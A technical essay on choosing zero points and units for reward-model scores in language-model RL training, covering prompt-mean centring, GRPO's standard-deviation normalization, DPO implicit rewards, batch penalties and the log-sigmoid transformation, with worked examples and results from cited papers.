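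Economists often anchor on doing nothing or on keeping the status quo, and sometimes they know what that option is worth. A standard reply such as "I can't answer that" has no fixed value, because it is a good response to some prompts and a bad one to others. Hao and colleagues also describe taking g from data, for example from patients' average outcomes under standard care. Similarly, people could rate a reward model's reference responses. That could make scores comparable across prompts if the ratings and the reward differences are in the same unit.

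An error in the anchor's score affects every other score in that state. Hao and colleagues show this in a simulator of sepsis treatment, where the anchor action is no treatment. Two estimation methods had similar overall errors in the values used to compute the reward, but their mean squared errors for the no-treatment action were 489.2 and 121.8. The errors in the final rewards were 18.62 and 4.76.

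### The prompt mean

Averaging over several reference responses makes the zero less dependent on an error in any one score. Many reinforcement learning methods sample n responses to each prompt and use their average:

r(x, y) − (r(x, y1) + … + r(x, yn)) / n.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model on creative writing with this formula. Some methods instead subtract the average score of only the other n − 1 responses. This multiplies every centred score by n / (n − 1), so with four responses each score is a third larger in magnitude.

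A centred score measures how much better a response is than the policy's usual response to that prompt, so it cannot measure how good the policy is. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train programming agents with a reward of 1 if the agent's code passes the tests and 0 if it fails. If all attempts at a task pass, or all fail, every centred reward is zero.

The zero also moves during training. Under Model A, response b has a centred score of 0 when the policy writes a, b and c equally often. Once the policy writes them with probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, b's centred score falls to −0.58, although neither the response nor the reward model has changed. The average centred score is zero at every stage, so it cannot be used to track progress. Centring can also remove useful information about differences between prompts, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found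 when they filtered responses by centred scores.

### A penalty on the batch average

A developer can also build the zero into the reward model's training. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, add a penalty to the Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = Bradley–Terry loss + λ × (average score in the batch)².

The average covers the preferred and rejected responses to all prompts in the batch, so positive and negative offsets can cancel. Eisenstein and colleagues' earlier penalty for ensembles applies to each pair separately, so it pulls every prompt's scores towards zero.

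If each batch contains n pairs drawn at random from the six in the running example, the expected penalty, before multiplying by λ, is the square of the overall average score plus the variance of the pair averages divided by n. This is 2.25 + 2.42/n for Model A and 0.25 + 110.42/n for Model A′. The penalty is much lower for A when n is 1, but lower for A′ when n exceeds 54, even though A′'s average scores for the two prompts are 21 points apart. A penalty computed on large batches therefore does little to give prompts a common zero.

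Hong and colleagues instead wanted to make reward models more accurate on unfamiliar text. They found that ordinary training barely changes the overall size of the final layer's weights but makes the internal states that this layer turns into scores vary more and more in size. They regard this growing variation as a form of overconfidence, and the penalty reduced it.

The paper's explanation of the penalty does not match its formula. According to the explanation, the penalty pushes each score towards zero in proportion to that score, which would shrink extreme scores directly. Differentiating the formula shows that it pushes every score in the batch equally, in proportion to the batch average. Any effect on extreme scores must be indirect, for example because they shift their batch's average.

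The table gives accuracy in percent on RM-Bench, a benchmark that groups response pairs by difficulty.

| λ | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

The penalty raises accuracy on hard pairs and lowers it on easy pairs by about the same amount. Hong and colleagues consider this a good tradeoff because RM-Bench found that accuracy on hard pairs best predicted a trained policy's performance, while accuracy on easy pairs barely predicted it.

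They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with the λ = 0.001 reward model. Its length-adjusted win rate was 9.02%, compared with 8.41% for a policy trained with the unpenalized reward model, and its responses were 39% shorter. Another team had published the unpenalized model, so other differences in training may have contributed to these results.

None of these results depends on where the zero is, because accuracy compares responses to the same prompt and the training algorithm subtracts the average score of the other responses to that prompt. So the experiments are evidence that the penalty works as regularization, but not that it makes scores comparable across prompts.

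### The zero in direct preference optimization

A policy trained by direct preference optimization has an implicit reward of

β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)).

A response has zero reward if its probability is the same under the policy and the reference model. If the policy is optimal for some reward r, this convention is equivalent to subtracting β log Z(x) from r, where Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over responses sampled from the reference model.

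The implicit reward thus depends on how often the reference model produces the response. In the earlier example, where the reference model produces a, b and c equally often, response a has an implicit reward of 0.69. If the reference model instead produces response a 90% of the time and b and c 5% of the time each, its implicit reward falls to 0.08. A low value can therefore mean that the response was already common rather than poor.

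Averaging implicit rewards over the policy's own responses is also misleading. The average equals β times the KL divergence from the reference model, which is 0.27 in the first case and is never negative, so even a policy that training had made worse would get a positive average.

### Standard deviations within a prompt

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, divides the centred scores by their standard deviation for the same prompt:

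(r(x, y) − prompt mean) / (prompt standard deviation + ε).

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. For prompt 1, Models A, A′ and B all give 1.22, 0 and −1.22. The formula removes each prompt's offset and scale factor, whereas a single β could not remove scale factors that differ between prompts.

But it shares *DARC*'s drawback of enlarging trivial differences. Scores of 0.01, 0 and −0.01 also become 1.22, 0 and −1.22, unless ε is large enough to change the result noticeably. If the three responses are equally good and their scores differ only because of small errors in the reward model, training gives those errors as much weight as a large difference in quality.

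The division also changes how much each prompt counts when the reward is pass or fail. If four of eight responses pass, the division raises the centred reward for each pass from 0.5 to 1. If only one of eight passes, the division raises its centred reward from 0.875 to 2.65. GRPO therefore gives extra weight to rare successes and rare failures. Motwani and colleagues use a version of GRPO without the division.

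With two samples, only the order survives. If the scores are u and v, with u the larger, they lie (u − v)/2 above and below their mean. Their standard deviation is also (u − v)/2, so the normalized scores are always 1 and −1. (With the n − 1 formula for the standard deviation, they are 0.71 and −0.71.)

*Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cho and Han, 2026) shows that this can ruin training. Evolution strategies adjust a model without computing gradients. They try a random change to the model's parameters and its opposite, and record the difference in reward. They repeat this for several random changes, then move the parameters along each one in proportion to its reward difference.

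Cho and Han used two random changes per step, and the reward was the share of correct answers in a batch of 16. They tested three model sizes on two tasks, school mathematics and classifying questions. When they normalized the two reward differences, accuracy fell towards zero in all six combinations of model size and task. Without normalization, no model collapsed, and accuracy improved in five of the six combinations.

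Normalization makes every update the same size, even when the rewards differ by only one answer and the update would otherwise be small. It can also turn an update in the wrong direction. If one change raises the reward by 0.25 and another raises it by 0.06, the normalized values are 1 and −1, so the algorithm moves away from the second change even though it helped.

Wu and colleagues use a dead zone to try to ignore small differences in score. Their policy compares its own failed attempts at each programming task, and a Bradley–Terry model turns the comparisons into scores. They standardize these scores, set those within half a standard deviation of the mean to zero, and convert the rest into bonuses or penalties of up to 0.15.

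The dead zone removes attempts that are close to their group's average, but it cannot detect a group whose attempts are nearly equal, because standardization has already enlarged the differences. In a group of two failed attempts, the standardized scores are 0.71 and −0.71, both outside the dead zone. A final rescaling turns them into 0.15 and −0.15, however small the original difference.

The limit of 0.15 ensures a failed attempt never gets a higher reward than a successful one. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the method raised a 14-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 32.1% to 34.7%. Random bonuses in the same range did not produce this improvement, so the policy's comparisons must have carried some information.

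Hong and colleagues tested a unit that depends on the two scores in a pair. They replaced the gap in the Bradley–Terry loss with

(r1 − r2) / √(r1² + r2²).

This did worse than the ordinary loss in every test of generalization. The formula has two problems that may explain the result. It depends on the offset, since the value for a and b is 1 under Model A but 0.07 under Model A′. It also can't exceed √2, so the reward model can never predict more than 80% agreement, even for pairs on which all annotators agree.

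### Ranges and quantiles

Range normalization gives the lowest observed score 0 and the highest 1:

(r − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

One extreme score can determine the unit. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 become 0, 0.5 and 1, but adding a score of 100 turns them into 0, 0.01 and 0.02. The range also grows with the number of scores. For a normal distribution, it averages about 3.1 standard deviations with 10 scores and 6.5 with 1,000, so going from 10 to 1,000 responses roughly halves every normalized gap. When the scores are averages for whole systems, adding or removing one system can change the normalized scores of all the others, as in the earlier example from *EmoReward*.

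Quantiles are much less sensitive to extreme scores. The normalized score is the share of reference responses to the same prompt that score lower than y. Like the rank-based metrics, it depends only on the order of the scores for each prompt, so a response that scores above all the references gets 1, no matter how far above them it is.

Motwani and colleagues calculate a similar quantity without any scores. A copy of the initial model compares every pair of responses to a prompt, and each response's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. If every comparison has a winner, these rewards average 0.5, so their average doesn't rise as the model improves. They instead had people compare the trained model's stories with the initial model's, and the trained model won 70.5% of the comparisons.

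### The log-sigmoid of a centred reward

Subtracting a chosen zero point from reward scores and dividing by a unit preserves the relative sizes of the gaps between the scores of responses to the same prompt. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue that training should use a transformation that changes these relative sizes.

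The derivation begins with the desired policy, which writes responses as the initial policy π_ref would if we kept only the good ones. By Bayes' rule, its probability of writing y in response to x is proportional to π_ref(y | x) × p(good | x, y). Raising the second factor to the power 1/β controls how strongly the policy favours good responses.

If u is the reward used in training, the optimal policy under a KL penalty is proportional to π_ref(y | x) exp(u/β). The two policies are the same if u = log p(good | x, y). Wang and colleagues count a response as good if an annotator would prefer it to a reference response. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability of this, so

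u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref)).

The subtraction has to come before σ and the logarithm, because an offset inside them would change the gaps between responses. An offset added to u would not affect the optimal policy.

u rises almost one point for each point of r when r is well below the reference, and levels off near zero when r is well above it. Suppose one response would beat the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. With β = 1, training on the raw reward multiplies the odds of the better response over the other by 10, while training on u multiplies them by only 1.01. Wang and colleagues doubt that a reward model can reliably distinguish two such responses, and if the reference is already good, a user would hardly notice the difference.

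### Choosing the reference response

How much the transformation changes the policy depends on the reference response. The table shows the optimal policies for Model A's scores of 1, 0 and −1, with β = 1 and an initial policy that produces the three responses equally often.

| Score of the reference response | Probability of a | Probability of b | Probability of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
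| 1 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| −1 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| −5 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

If the reference is much better than all three responses, the policy is nearly the same as with the raw reward (0.67, 0.24 and 0.09). If the reference is much worse, all three responses count as good and the policy hardly changes from the initial one. Wang and colleagues recommend a good reference that the policy can match, such as the 85th percentile of the initial policy's scores for the prompt.

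The scale matters too, and adjusting β can no longer compensate for it. After the transformation, with b as the reference, Model B at β = 3 gives probabilities of 0.46, 0.37 and 0.17, while Model A at β = 1 gives 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18. The derivation assumes that σ of the gap is the true preference probability, so a reward model with inflated gaps leads to the wrong policy even if it ranks every response correctly.

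### Combining rewards for several qualities

Wang and colleagues also use the transformation to combine reward models, for example one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. If a response has to be good in every respect and the judgments are independent, its probability of success is the product of the separate probabilities. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

u(x, y) = log σ(r1(x, y) − r1(x, y_ref1)) + log σ(r2(x, y) − r2(x, y_ref2)) + …

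Suppose one response would beat the reference 90% of the time on each of two qualities, and another would beat it 45% of the time on the first and 99% on the second. Their raw rewards have equal sums because the second response's high score on the second quality makes up for its low score on the first. The products of their win probabilities are 0.81 and 0.45, a ratio of 1.8 to 1, so the transformed reward is higher for the balanced response.

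The independence assumption may fail. If the same annotators reject the balanced response on both qualities, its chance of being good on both is 90%, rather than the 81% that independence implies. The formula has no explicit weights, but the references play a similar role. A lower reference for helpfulness makes helpfulness easier to satisfy, so training concentrates on harmlessness.

### Testing the transformation

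Wang and colleagues trained 220-million-parameter reward models on public datasets of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They then trained a small PaLM 2 language model with PPO at many KL penalty strengths. For helpfulness, they estimated the 85th percentile from 64 responses per prompt. For harmlessness, they used variations of "I can't answer that" as references.

The transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw reward at every KL divergence, whether a larger reward model or a separate language model judged the responses. The policies trained on it also formatted answers as lists less often and told users to consult a professional less often, two habits that the reward models scored too highly.

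The larger reward model's results are weaker evidence than the language model judge's. Wang and colleagues trained the larger model on the same preference data as the smaller ones, so it may share their errors. For helpfulness, a response counted as a win if the larger model scored it above the 85th percentile of the initial policy's scores, which is close to what the transformed reward optimizes. Wang and colleagues report consistent results with other percentiles. The language model judge compared responses directly with samples from the initial policy.

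They also tested the two parts of the transformation separately on helpfulness. Centring alone made no difference, as expected from the formula for the optimal policy. The log-sigmoid alone gave worse results than the raw reward. Without centring, every prompt has a reference score of zero, which may be far too high for one prompt and far too low for another.

For the combined rewards, they compared the transformed sum with the best of nine weighted sums of the raw rewards. The transformed sum did better in both best-of-n sampling and PPO training, and produced more responses that did reasonably well on both qualities. They used the median as the reference for both qualities in best-of-n sampling, but the 75th percentile for helpfulness in PPO. They acknowledge that these choices are probably not optimal, so a developer with other reward models would have to choose references again.

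### Reporting three measures

No single normalized score suits every comparison, so Wilhelm and Kao report the native reward, a range-normalized reward and the accuracy of the final answers. To study how to divide a fixed computing budget, they varied the share used for updating the policy rather than for generating and scoring responses.

Researchers can use the native reward to find which split of computation works best under one reward system. Wilhelm and Kao found that the native reward was highest when about 72% of the computation went to updates for three rewards based on simple rules, and about 45% for two rewards designed to value good reasoning steps. These results don't require a common unit, because each run is compared only with others that used the same reward.

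Training used GRPO with two responses per prompt. In GRPO's standard form, two different scores always become 1 and −1, so even if the reward gives partial credit, training would depend only on which response scored higher, not on the size of the gap. The native reward is still a valid measure of the finished policy.

The range-normalized reward puts all the reward systems on one axis, but it can make noise look like a strong effect. One run always gets 0 and another 1, even if the split has no effect. With nine runs per reward system and budget, random variation alone would produce an average range of about three standard deviations. In the model-size comparison, a constant predicted the reward of left-out runs better than any fitted curve. Readers therefore need the native range and repeated runs to judge whether a peak in the normalized reward is real.

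Only accuracy can be used to compare all the reward systems, and the differences in accuracy were small. The best run for each system answered between 69.8% and 71.4% of 500 mathematics questions correctly, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points for each figure. Wilhelm and Kao also had one judge score the reasoning for three of the systems. Ranking these systems by their best judge scores reverses their order by accuracy, so the choice of measure determined which system looked best even on a common scale.
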